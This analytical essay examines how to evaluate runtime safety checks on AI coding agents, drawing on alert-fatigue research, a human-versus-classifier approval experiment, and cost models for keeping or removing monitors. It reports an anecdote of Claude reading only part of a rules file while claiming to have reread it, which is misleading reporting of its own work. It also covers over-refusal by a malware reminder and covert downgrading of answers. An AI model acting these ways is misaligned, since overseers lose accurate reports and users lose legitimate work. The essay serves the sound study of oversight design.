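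Hidden checks also make errors harder to find, and outsiders had no way to test Anthropic's claim that there were very few false positives. A researcher comparing models on training code could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the limit of Fable 5's ability. But Anthropic was probably right that visible notices help people evade the check. It has not published false positive rates for the hidden and visible versions, so the change's effect on the number of wrongful downgrades is unknown. With the visible version, customers who use Fable 5 through the API at least receive a reason for each refusal, so they can count the refusals and check whether their requests were harmless.

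## Measuring fatigue in people who review alerts

People can stop paying attention to a check without switching it off. This is a familiar problem in security operations centres, where analysts watch a company's network and sort alarms, most of them harmless. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) say alert fatigue occurs when false alerts overwhelm analysts, who then tend to miss real attacks.

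In one company's network, six rules in a single detection tool produced 15,060 alerts in a week, some of them from a simulated attack. Reading them all at one minute each would take 251 hours, a full week's work for more than six people, and the company also runs other detection tools.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. One lead analyst said that 99% of alarms were false positives and that staff still had to look at them.

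The interviews showed that analysts use "false positive" for two things: false alarms, in which nothing relevant to security has happened, and benign triggers, the accurate matches on harmless activity that were also common at the supercomputing centre. For example, one centre had a customer that sells a product called a "drop table". The same words form a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. Other rules correctly identified outdated versions of Java at companies that had many of them and chose to keep them. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that benign triggers made up most of the 99%.

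A benign trigger takes up an analyst's time just as a false alarm does, but a more accurate detector won't remove it. Most approval prompts in a coding agent are probably benign triggers. The prompt is accurate because the user's settings don't cover the command, but the command is harmless. Approving that kind of command in advance would remove the prompt.

The distinction may also explain why studies disagree. In earlier research by Kokulu and colleagues, analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. Analysts who don't count benign triggers as false positives could hold that view even if most of their alarms are harmless. Neither position is backed by a reliable rate of harmless alarms. One respondent to the 2022 survey found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another found 50 in 200.

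### Recent measurements from security teams

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre six cases based on the centre's own alarms. The analysts correctly decided whether the alarm was real in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause.

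The 83% is less impressive than it sounds, because at least four of the six cases seem to have been false alarms. An analyst who called every case a false alarm would then have been right at least two thirds of the time. The study also can't show whether analysts get worse as alarms accumulate, because each judged only six cases.

Uetz and colleagues tested a possible remedy, ranking alerts so that analysts read the most suspicious ones first. Their ranking uses simple features, such as how rare an alert is and how many different rules the same machine has set off. On average over eight datasets, mostly from test networks, a real alert ranked above a false one 92% of the time. Ranking by the severity level that each rule's author assigned achieved 72%, and a random order would achieve 50%. Analysts with limited time should therefore find more attacks with this ranking. It is reasonable to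 guess that they would also be less fatigued, but the experiment did not test this.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, defines alert fatigue as any of three quantities exceeding a limit suited to the centre: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the false positive rate, or the loss of decision quality over time. But the false positive rate measures the alerts themselves, so a centre could meet this definition even if its analysts were not fatigued. Loss of decision quality is closest to what most people mean by fatigue, but it is also the hardest to measure, because someone has to know which decisions were correct.

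### Repeated reminders in medicine

Doctors' record systems show reminders about vaccines, screening and tests, much as an AI product shows prompts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.3 million of these reminders, shown to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders they received.

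Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them, with the acceptance rate 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit. This is a relative change, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats.

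The number of patients and visits made no clear difference, so being busy was not enough to explain the pattern. Clinicians also did not steadily lose interest in new reminders. Ancker and colleagues followed six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study, and acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccine reminder. Many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by then. Six reminders are too few to rule out a steady decline, and in an earlier trial by other researchers, the response rate for alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

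The study compared clinicians with one another and did not vary the number of reminders at random. Low acceptance could also partly cause the repeats, since an ignored reminder may well appear again at the next visit. The figures are good evidence that people respond less when they get many repetitive reminders, but they don't show how many important ones the clinicians missed, because ignoring a reminder is often the right decision.

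### Missing what is rare

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they have never had a false alarm. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners examine. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that volunteers in that experiment missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

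The effect also seems to occur among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Only about 1% of the images still showed cancer after these additions. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%. The setting also changed, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were clearly visible.

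How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the earlier example of a million actions a day, one action in 10,000 was dangerous, about 15 times rarer than that 0.15% threshold. A reviewer who reliably notices a common danger, such as deleting files, may therefore overlook an unusual one.

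Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff gave ten of their 20 volunteers a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of images contained a target, those volunteers initially missed 27% of targets, but only 10% after corrections. They had often noticed the target just after giving the wrong answer. This seems relevant to approval prompts, which people can answer quickly, but less so to radiology, where a reader may spend a minute on an image.

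Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose another cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They interrupted 60 people during a search task to ask whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, they attributed the bulk of the rarity effect to wandering attention. The evidence depends on people reporting their own thoughts, and the rare targets appeared in 10% of images, which is common compared with most real dangers.

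### Separating overload, distrust and rarity

These studies involve three mechanisms that can all look like fatigue.

| Mechanism | What happens to the reviewer | When misses should increase | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | There are more alerts than the reviewer has the time or attention to judge | When alerts arrive faster or the work gets harder | Fewer alerts per person, especially fewer repeats |
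| Learned distrust | The reviewer finds that a particular kind of alert is usually wrong | When that kind of alert appears, even on a quiet day | More accurate alerts, or separating the reliable ones from the rest |
| Rarity | The reviewer expects to find nothing, and searches less or needs more convincing | When harmful items become rarer, even if the pace stays the same | More frequent examples of the harm, or a chance to correct a hasty answer |

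Overload and distrust often occur together. Repeated medical reminders add work, and clinicians also learn from them that reminders tend to be uninformative, so the results from New York fit both explanations. When harm becomes rarer, a check's precision falls, which also encourages distrust.

An evaluator can partly separate these causes by experiment. If reviewers miss more planted cases when the pace doubles but the share of harmful items stays the same, overload is a likely cause. If they miss more when harmful items become rarer at the same pace, the cause is rarity or distrust. Distrust should mostly affect the kind of alert that has been wrong, so comparing miss rates for that kind and a more reliable kind can help distinguish distrust from rarity.

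Asking reviewers how tired they are is a poor substitute for such a test, because those who have stopped reading prompts may not feel tired. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff reported less fatigue from alerts that were not useful. One explained that they felt no fatigue because they didn't rely on those alerts.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

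In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

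The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Adding human review to the classifier here would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. People caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed.

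Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline looks like fatigue, but it explains only a small part of the poor result. If testers had kept blocking 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did. They let most dangerous commands through even early in a session, before a long series of prompts could have tired them. Habits from earlier work, a lack of concern about a test environment, and difficulty recognising the danger could all have contributed.

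The fall from 17% to 5% may not mean that individual testers became less careful, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the experiment therefore compares different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of that command at random or assigned testers to sessions of different lengths. Suppose 60% of testers are careful and stop 25% of dangerous commands, while the other 40% click quickly and stop 5%. Together they stop 17%. If only the quick clickers reach 50 prompts, the rate falls to 5% even though nobody's behaviour has changed. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers got that far, and if only 20 did, 5% would be one person.

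It is also hard to know how closely the testers resemble ordinary users. They worked in an environment built for the study, so a mistaken approval could not destroy anything they cared about. They also didn't know the code as well as its owner would, and a command to delete a folder, for example, is hard to judge without knowing what the folder contains. Both facts probably made them less likely to object than a developer protecting their own project. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful.

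Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in this experiment. A reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%. This is a minor worry because the classifier had a low false positive rate on Anthropic's own traffic, but that rate comes from a different test. Anthropic also does not report how many distinct dangerous commands it used. If the testers saw only 20 between them, the 89% would depend heavily on which 20 Anthropic chose.

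Anthropic had a product to support and published the experiment in the announcement that made automatic mode the default, which is a reason to want an independent replication, ideally with developers working on their own projects. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that developers would have to catch these commands at more than six times the testers' rate to match the classifier. The experiment is strong evidence that approval prompts are a weak safeguard in such conditions, but it provides much weaker evidence of exactly how vigilance declines.

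### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that in real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, which describe how Claude intends to do a job. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many users approve individual commands by reflex.

That may be true, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence for it. When dangerous commands are rare, someone who rejects only those and someone who approves everything without reading will have almost the same approval rate. Users who reject 3% of prompts are presumably mostly rejecting unnecessary or mistaken commands.

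Plans also differ from commands in that a user may reject a plan because they would prefer another design, and asking for changes before the work starts takes little effort. The 39% shows that users are willing to disagree with Claude when they have something substantial to judge, but not that they should have rejected more commands.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode.

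This avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged more harmless sessions in automatic mode, that mode's percentage would be lower even with the same amount of harm. The result agrees with the experiment but can't show how much of the difference came from inattentive approval.

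### Whether models discount repeated reminders

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length, which is an advantage over the testers, whatever caused their decline. The classifier judges each action separately and doesn't get bored. But its input grows during a session because it includes the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions, so the result may not hold for sessions much longer than those in the experiment.

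It also reveals little about in-context safeguards. When a coding agent reads a malware reminder before its 80th file, its context already contains 79 copies of that reminder and 79 files that were probably harmless. This pattern could teach the agent to disregard the reminder, or the repetition could make it follow the reminder more strictly. Anthropic's 2025 test of the malware reminder did not cover this.

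One user's anecdote suggests that models may sometimes take shortcuts with repeated instructions. *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance* describes a program that intermittently told Claude to reread a file of coding rules. In one conversation, Claude began to open only the first part of the file but reported that it had reread the file. It read 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines on successive occasions.

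This is a single conversation, and the explanation that Claude had come to see rereading as unnecessary comes partly from Claude's own account afterwards. Commenters argued that skipping the file could be a sensible use of limited attention, since Claude had already read it, and one noted that the partial reading might not have made the code any worse. The case also differs from a safety reminder because Claude could choose how much of the file to load, whereas a reminder that the program inserts is in the context whether or not the model gives it any weight.

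A controlled test would place the same malicious file at the first, 20th or 80th read of a session, chosen at random, and run each session with and without the reminder. If the reminder increases refusals by 20 percentage points at the first read but only 5 at the 80th, its effect on the model has weakened. If refusals fall equally in both conditions, the length of the session is the more likely cause. The test should also include harmless files in the same positions, because a model that becomes stricter over time would refuse more legitimate work too.

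### What a team can track

A team should record how long each review takes, from when the prompt appears to when the reviewer answers it, and look at the whole distribution of times. At a normal reading speed of about 250 words a minute, a 30-word command takes around seven seconds to read. Someone who approves such commands in half a second is either recognising them at a glance or not reading them. A growing share of very fast answers to unfamiliar commands is therefore a warning sign.

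Long times are harder to interpret. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a security operations centre, timed analysts from when they loaded a ticket to when they closed it. Two of them had medians of 7.6 and 9.9 minutes, but the timer kept running through other alerts, handovers and the end of a shift. Response times for approval prompts can likewise include time the user spends away from the desk. Slow answers are also not always careful. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, people whose minds had wandered took longer to decide that a target was absent, and were less accurate.

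*Approval rate by position in the session.* The team can compare the first ten answers with the last ten within each session that has at least 50 prompts, so that a change in who is answering isn't mistaken for a change in behaviour. It should also compare similar commands, since users may approve more prompts later simply because the agent is repeating commands they have already checked. The share of prompts that repeat an earlier one is worth recording for this reason, and because the medical evidence suggests that repeats are a good place to start cutting.

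*Catches of planted cases* are the most informative of the three measures, since they show what reviewers do when an alert matters. The team should place the planted command at a random point in the session. Some planted cases should be harmless, so that a reviewer who rejects everything doesn't appear vigilant. Asking reviewers to explain a sample of their decisions would also show whether they stopped a command for the right reason.

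Detecting a fall as large as the one Anthropic reported, from 17% to 5%, takes about 110 dangerous cases early in sessions and 110 late. If 20 reviewers each see one planted case a week, the test takes 11 weeks. Detecting a fall from 17% to 14% would take about 2,300 cases in each position, which is impractical for most teams.

Planting cases can also change the behaviour being measured. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), volunteers found more rare targets when the researchers mixed in extra targets and told them afterwards what they had found or missed. The benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common, and was greatest for targets that resembled the extra ones. However, the additions raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%, far more than most teams could plant among real prompts.

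This is a reason to plant cases regularly and vary them if a team wants to improve vigilance. A team that wants to measure ordinary vigilance should instead plant few cases and delay the feedback. Otherwise the planted cases will give reviewers practice, and the measured catch rate will be too high for reviewers who have not had practice recently.

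## Deciding whether to keep, change or remove a check

A runtime safety check is worth running if the harm it prevents outweighs all of its costs. Over one day, its net value is

net value = N × b × (1 − m) × s × H − (N × k + N × (1 − b) × f × L + Q + U)

The part before the minus sign is the harm prevented, which is the number of marginal catches (harms that nothing else would have stopped) times the average harm. The part in brackets is the total cost of running the check, flagging harmless items, lowering the quality of work and changing how people behave.

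| Term | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| N | Items checked in a day | Logs |
| b | Base rate of harm | Audit that includes items the check let through |
| m | Miss rate | Seeded test |
| s | Share of catches that are marginal | Harmful examples run through the whole system with and without the check |
| H | Average harm from an item that gets through | Incident records, plus estimates for the worst cases |
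| k | Running cost per item | Token, computing and delay logs |
| f | False positive rate | Human review of a random sample of flags |
| L | Average loss from a false flag | Retries, waiting time, weaker answers and abandoned work |
| Q | Lost quality in work that the check did not block | Ablation |
| U | Cost of changed behaviour | Comparison of randomly assigned accounts |

If people review the flags, L includes their time, and m has to come from a test of the whole process, tired reviewers included.

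H, the average harm prevented by a marginal catch, is usually the hardest term to express in money. An evaluator can leave it out at first and divide the total cost by the number of marginal catches to get the cost per prevented harm. The check is worth running if H is larger than that cost.

### The million-action example in dollars

In the earlier example, 100 of a million daily actions are dangerous. The classifier catches 83 of them and wrongly blocks about 4,000 harmless actions. Suppose each check costs $0.001, each false block costs $0.50, and Q and U are zero for now. Running the classifier costs $1,000 a day and the false blocks cost $2,000, so the total is $3,000, or $36 per catch. If only a fifth of the catches are marginal, the classifier prevents about 17 harms a day at about $180 each.

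The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Better value | Cost per prevented harm | Worse value | Cost per prevented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost per check | $0.0001 | $130 | $0.01 | $720 |
| Loss per false block | $0.05 | $72 | $5 | $1,300 |
| False positive rate | 0.04% | $72 | 4% | $1,300 |
| Miss rate | 0% | $150 | 81% | $790 |
| Marginal share of catches | 100% | $36 | 2% | $1,800 |
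| Base rate | 1 in 1,000 | $18 | 1 in 100,000 | $1,800 |

Making the classifier free to run would lower the total cost by only a third, because the other costs would remain. The number of marginal catches is a product of factors that include the base rate and the marginal share, so a tenfold error in either one changes the number tenfold. The base rate matters most in practice because an evaluator may not know it to within a factor of 100. If one action in ten million is dangerous, the classifier makes a marginal catch about once every 60 days, and each prevented harm costs about $180,000.

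The assumed running cost is probably too low for a classifier like the one in Claude Code's automatic mode. Piebald lists a two-part, 16,651-token prompt that is apparently for that classifier. Even at $0.20 per million tokens, Anthropic's price for cached text on Claude Fable 5.2, processing the prompt costs $0.0033, not counting any text from the session. That would raise the cost per prevented harm from $180 to about $320. A company running its own model may pay less than the list price.

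The $0.50 could also be too low. It is a reasonable guess for a short retry, but if one false block in 100 ends an overnight job at a loss of $50, that adds another $0.50 to the average cost of a false block.

Lost quality from an in-context safeguard can exceed either of these costs. If the same million actions make up 10,000 sessions and each failed session costs $20, a reminder that lowers the success rate by two percentage points costs $4,000 a day. Even the 800-task test described earlier could miss a drop of that size, so the evaluator should calculate the net value at both ends of the confidence interval for Q.

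### Estimating average harm and marginal share

Incident records tend to understate the average harm because they seldom include the worst cases. Suppose most dangerous actions cost $500 but one in 10,000 costs $100 million, so the true average is about $10,500. A classifier that prevents 17 harms a day would prevent a $100 million harm about once every 600 days. A year of records would more likely than not include no such harm, and the average calculated from them would be $500. The evaluator should estimate rare, severe harms separately and add them to the estimate.

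The marginal share depends on what would happen without the check. Anthropic says automatic mode, with its 17% miss rate, is a substantial improvement for someone who had turned off all permission prompts, but arguably a step back for someone who had carefully approved every action. In Anthropic's later experiment with professional testers, the classifier blocked 937 dangerous commands, 800 of which the testers had approved. Compared with reviewers like those, about 85% of the classifier's catches are marginal. If such reviewers were added to a classifier that was already running, only 4% of their catches would be marginal.

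### Two published accounts of costs and benefits

*AgentGuard* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of what one guardrail for coding agents did. Three reviewers compared 300 runs with the guardrail, across 100 tasks, to runs of the same agent without it. The guardrail prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs and made things worse in 32, including seven in which it introduced an abnormal action. In 55 runs, it caused the agent to leave harmless work unfinished. The average cost of a run rose from $0.158 to $0.162.

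On those tasks, the guardrail was clearly worth having. But the agent without it did something abnormal in at least 43% of runs, far more often than in most everyday work. In 26 of the 300 runs, the guardrail left harmless work unfinished without preventing anything. At that rate, in 10,000 ordinary runs with only ten dangerous ones, it would prevent at most ten abnormal actions and leave work unfinished about 870 times. The guardrail probably leaves ordinary work unfinished less often than that, but a company would need to measure the rate before relying on the favourable result.

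The evidence on Claude Code's malware reminder has the opposite weakness. Rentier Digital's blog post *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* reports that one user recorded 10,040 reminders in 32 days. None concerned actual malware, and the post estimates that they cost about $133 a month. That estimate implies more than 500 tokens per reminder, but Piebald counted 87, so it presumably includes rereading or other text.

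The reminder probably had only downsides for this user, but the record is weak evidence of its value across all users. People who record reminders in order to complain about them are unlikely to want help improving malware. The 10,040 clean reads all came from one developer, so for estimating how often anyone opens malware, they are closer to one observation than to 10,040. In Anthropic's 2025 test, models refused many more malicious requests when given the reminder together with some extra instructions. The reminder may therefore have stopped some requests that those models would otherwise have accepted, and the case for removing it depends on how well newer models refuse without it.

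### Arguments for keeping a silent check

A check that almost never catches anything has a very high cost per prevented harm, but preventing a single catastrophe could repay years of spending. The classifier in the example costs about $1.1 million a year. If it guards against a disaster that would cause $10 billion in damage, it breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.011 percentage points.

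Nobody can confirm or refute such a small reduction from experience, so this argument could justify almost any check. To make it credible, the evaluator needs evidence from a seeded test that the check would catch a realistic attempt, and a comparison with other ways of reducing the same risk. Suppose the classifier on its own lowers the chance by 0.02 points, worth $2 million a year, and a different check lowers it by 0.018 points for $300,000. If adding the classifier to that check lowers the chance by another 0.004 points, worth $400,000, the classifier is no longer worth its $1.1 million cost.

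*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies a similar comparison to whole model releases. It separates the harm that would occur anyway from the harm that AI adds, then compares ways of releasing a model by how much each reduces exposure to the added harm. In its June 2026 estimates for cyberattacks, only internal use of the most advanced models falls clearly within the acceptable range. The paper describes its dollar figures as illustrative and recommends replacing them with audited data on safeguards. That seems right, since the comparison is useful even if the current estimates are poor.

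Anthropic chose to use a broad biology classifier rather than delay Fable 5. The classifier blocked requests that were very likely harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. Such a margin can be sensible while a company knows little about its classifier's errors, but it becomes harder to justify as the company learns more. Anthropic later narrowed its margin.

A check that rarely finds anything may also be a backup. Suppose the classifier has no marginal catches while the other safeguards work, but those safeguards fail 1% of the time, or three to four days a year. On those days, all 83 of its daily catches are marginal, an average of 0.83 a day over the year. Each prevented harm then costs about $3,600, which could be worth paying to avoid losing a production database.

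The backup has to keep working when something disables the other safeguards. The setting that turned off Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers on its contractor platforms would also have disabled any backup that depended on it. Monitoring the main safeguards and starting the backup only when one fails may take fewer resources, as may stopping risky actions until the main safeguard returns. Claude Code has taken the second approach in some configurations since November 6, 2026. In those configurations, if Anthropic's server cannot check an action in automatic mode, the program asks the user or denies the action instead of using its built-in classifier.

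A safeguard may also deter misuse, even if skilled users can defeat it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses an economic model to study the release of AI systems that anyone can download and modify. Sophisticated users can remove the safeguards, but the safeguards may still deter opportunistic users. Of two otherwise equal releases, the one with safeguards is better when the harm from the misuse they deter exceeds the value of the defensive work they slow down. The economic model doesn't establish which is larger for any real safeguard.

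A check's deterrent effect can also fade. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which concerns AI in academic peer review, warns that sophisticated participants may adapt to a control while its false positives continue to burden ordinary users. A company that defends a check as a deterrent should therefore have evidence that attempts fell when people learned of it, and should later test whether the effect has lasted.

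If a check deters people, removing it may bring them back. The base rate measured while the check is running would then be too low to use when deciding whether to remove it. In the example with one dangerous action in ten million, suppose removing the classifier would raise the rate to one in 100,000. At that rate, each prevented harm costs $1,800 rather than $180,000.

A company can test whether a check deters attempts by putting it in shadow mode, where it runs but doesn't block anything, for a random part of the traffic and telling those users about the change. If attempts rise, the company can start enforcing the check again. The experiment is reasonable for a check on deleted files, but not for one on biological weapons. In the example, shadow mode for all traffic would avoid the $2,000 of daily false blocks but still cost $1,000 to run.

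### Matching the change to the problem

If refusals or mistakes disappear when the wording changes, rewording the check is the easiest fix. Rentier Digital suggests putting the condition before the instruction in the malware reminder: if the file appears to be malware, refuse to improve it; otherwise, proceed normally. This would probably have helped the agents that correctly judged a file harmless and then refused to edit it. The new wording also needs testing on malicious files, because a clearer exception could reduce correct refusals.

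If most of the cost comes from repetition, the program can add the reminder once per session. In the earlier example of 80 file reads on Fable 5.2, a single 70-token reminder at the first read would cost about 0.2 cents instead of 10. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models sometimes needed repeated instructions, or were more likely to follow instructions near the end of the context. For its newest models, it reports that it could delete repeated instructions on using tools. An evaluator should confirm that a single safety reminder still works at the 80th file. Each subagent also needs its own copy because it starts with a separate context.

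False positives that cluster in one kind of action are a reason to narrow the check. Suppose uploads to a company's own storage make up 10% of the checked actions and 60% of the false blocks, but only one of the 17 harms the check prevents each day. Checking the uploads costs $1,300 to prevent that one harm, while checking the other actions costs about $110 per prevented harm. The company could exempt uploads to storage it recognises and continue to check everything else.

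On April 16, 2026, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from asking permission for some harmless commands, such as listing files whose names match a pattern. The next day, a user's general permission to search for files stopped covering searches that delete files or run other programs. Narrowing a check to skip cases where it finds nothing can leave users with more patience for prompts about real dangers.

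When running costs dominate, a cheap first stage can screen out most items before the expensive stage runs. In the example, a first stage that costs a tenth as much and passes on 8.5% of actions would lower the daily running cost from $1,000 to $185. If it also loses 5% of the marginal catches, the cost per prevented harm falls from $180 to about $140. However, the change saves only about $980 for each additional harm it lets through, so it is a mistake if the average harm costs more than that. Cost per prevented harm is useful for judging whether one check is worth having, but net value is better for choosing between two versions.

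If an ablation shows that a reminder lowers the quality of the work and rewording doesn't help, a separate classifier can run the check instead. Its instructions stay out of the agent's context, so they can't distract the agent. The classifier adds its own running cost and may have less information than the agent. For example, Anthropic withholds tool results from automatic mode's classifier to protect it from prompt injection. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

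Running a check on a random tenth of actions costs a tenth as much but catches only a tenth as many isolated harms, so each prevented harm still costs $180. Sampling works better when the same account makes many harmful requests and the company can act against the account. If an account sends 50 harmful requests, a check that runs on 10% of requests and misses 17% of the harmful ones it sees has about a 99% chance of flagging at least one.

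Review after the action may be enough when the damage is reversible and a check's main drawbacks are delay and false blocks. Claude Code's automatic mode already handles edits inside a project this way. When a subagent finishes, the classifier also reviews everything the subagent did. If it flags something, the main agent gets a warning and the work is kept, so a false flag does little harm. Actions that can't be undone, such as sending a password to a stranger, still need a check beforehand.

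Removing a check is right if it has few or no marginal catches, even with other safeguards switched off, and no version with less overhead has a positive net value. A better safeguard can also make a check unnecessary. Until October 31, 2026, Claude Code could ask users to approve settings that their organisation's administrators had distributed through Anthropic's servers. On Team and Enterprise accounts, it now applies these settings without asking and rejects a stored copy that fails verification. Users were not well placed to judge whether the settings were genuine, so the automatic check is probably safer and less annoying.

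### Setting limits and a review date before launch

It is easier to agree on what would count as failure before anyone has an interest in keeping the check. For the classifier in the example, a written record might contain:

- The purpose: stop dangerous actions that the agent's training and the user's settings do not prevent.
- The expected catches: about 83 correct flags a day, of which about 17 are marginal, and a miss rate below 25% in a seeded test.
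- The cost limits: $4,000 a day, a false positive rate of 0.5%, and no group of users with false blocks in more than half of its sessions.
- The review date: 90 days after launch, and earlier if the guarded model or another safeguard changes.
- The conditions for removal: a cost per prevented harm above $1,000 at two consecutive reviews, unless a seeded test shows that the classifier is a useful backup.
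- The person who has to make the decision.

The review date should be late enough that having no correct flags by then would be good evidence of a problem. With 83 correct flags expected each day, one day without any would almost certainly indicate a fault. If only one action in ten million is dangerous, the classifier should make a correct flag about every 12 days. By the rule of three, the company would then have to wait about 36 days without one before it had good evidence that something was wrong with the estimate or the classifier.

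Someone also has to decide what happens if the review doesn't take place. An ordinary check could return to shadow mode by default, which ends the false blocks and means that anyone who wants enforcement has to make the case for it. For a check against catastrophic harm, it is safer to keep enforcing it and escalate the overdue review to senior staff.

A temporary safeguard without a firm deadline can outlast much of its purpose, as one at Anthropic appears to have done. In March 2026, the company added hidden tracking code to Claude Code as an "experiment" to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. Ars Technica (2026) reported in July that, according to the Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar, the company had been meaning to remove the code for a while because it had since introduced stronger measures. Privacy advocates were also objecting to the code. Anthropic does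 set end dates for some ordinary features. On October 30, for example, it announced that a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.8 would end on November 30. Temporary safeguards could have end dates too.

### Adding and withdrawing checks in stages

A new check can start in shadow mode, then act on a small random share of accounts, then on all of them, with a pause at each stage to compare its results with the written limits. To remove a check, the company can reverse these stages by first ending enforcement for a small share of accounts while still recording what the check would have flagged, then switching it off only after reviewers have looked for harm in the unprotected traffic.

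Removing several checks at once makes the result hard to interpret. An engineer at Anthropic had this problem while simplifying a system in which one agent wrote software and another tested it. After a radical cut, the system performed worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time.

The system's evaluator, the agent that tested the software, also became less useful when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5. It still helped on the hardest parts of a project, but was unnecessary overhead on tasks the newer model could do well alone. The evaluator checked quality rather than safety, and the engineer's account is not a controlled trial. But a safety check can lose its value in the same way if a new model stops making the mistakes the check was meant to catch.

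A new model can also make a check more necessary, or turn a harmless instruction into a harmful one, as may have happened with the malware reminder and Opus 4.7. The company should therefore repeat the seeded test, the ablation and the count of marginal catches for each new model before release. If the results differ, each model can have its own version of the check. After its April length limit lowered a coding score, Anthropic told its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the intended model.

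Companies that build their own agents have the same maintenance to do. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* lists a feature that finds parts of an agent's code written for older models, including injected reminders, and proposes changes. This could help a team find forgotten reminders. The team should still run the harmful examples without a safety reminder before accepting a proposal to delete it.
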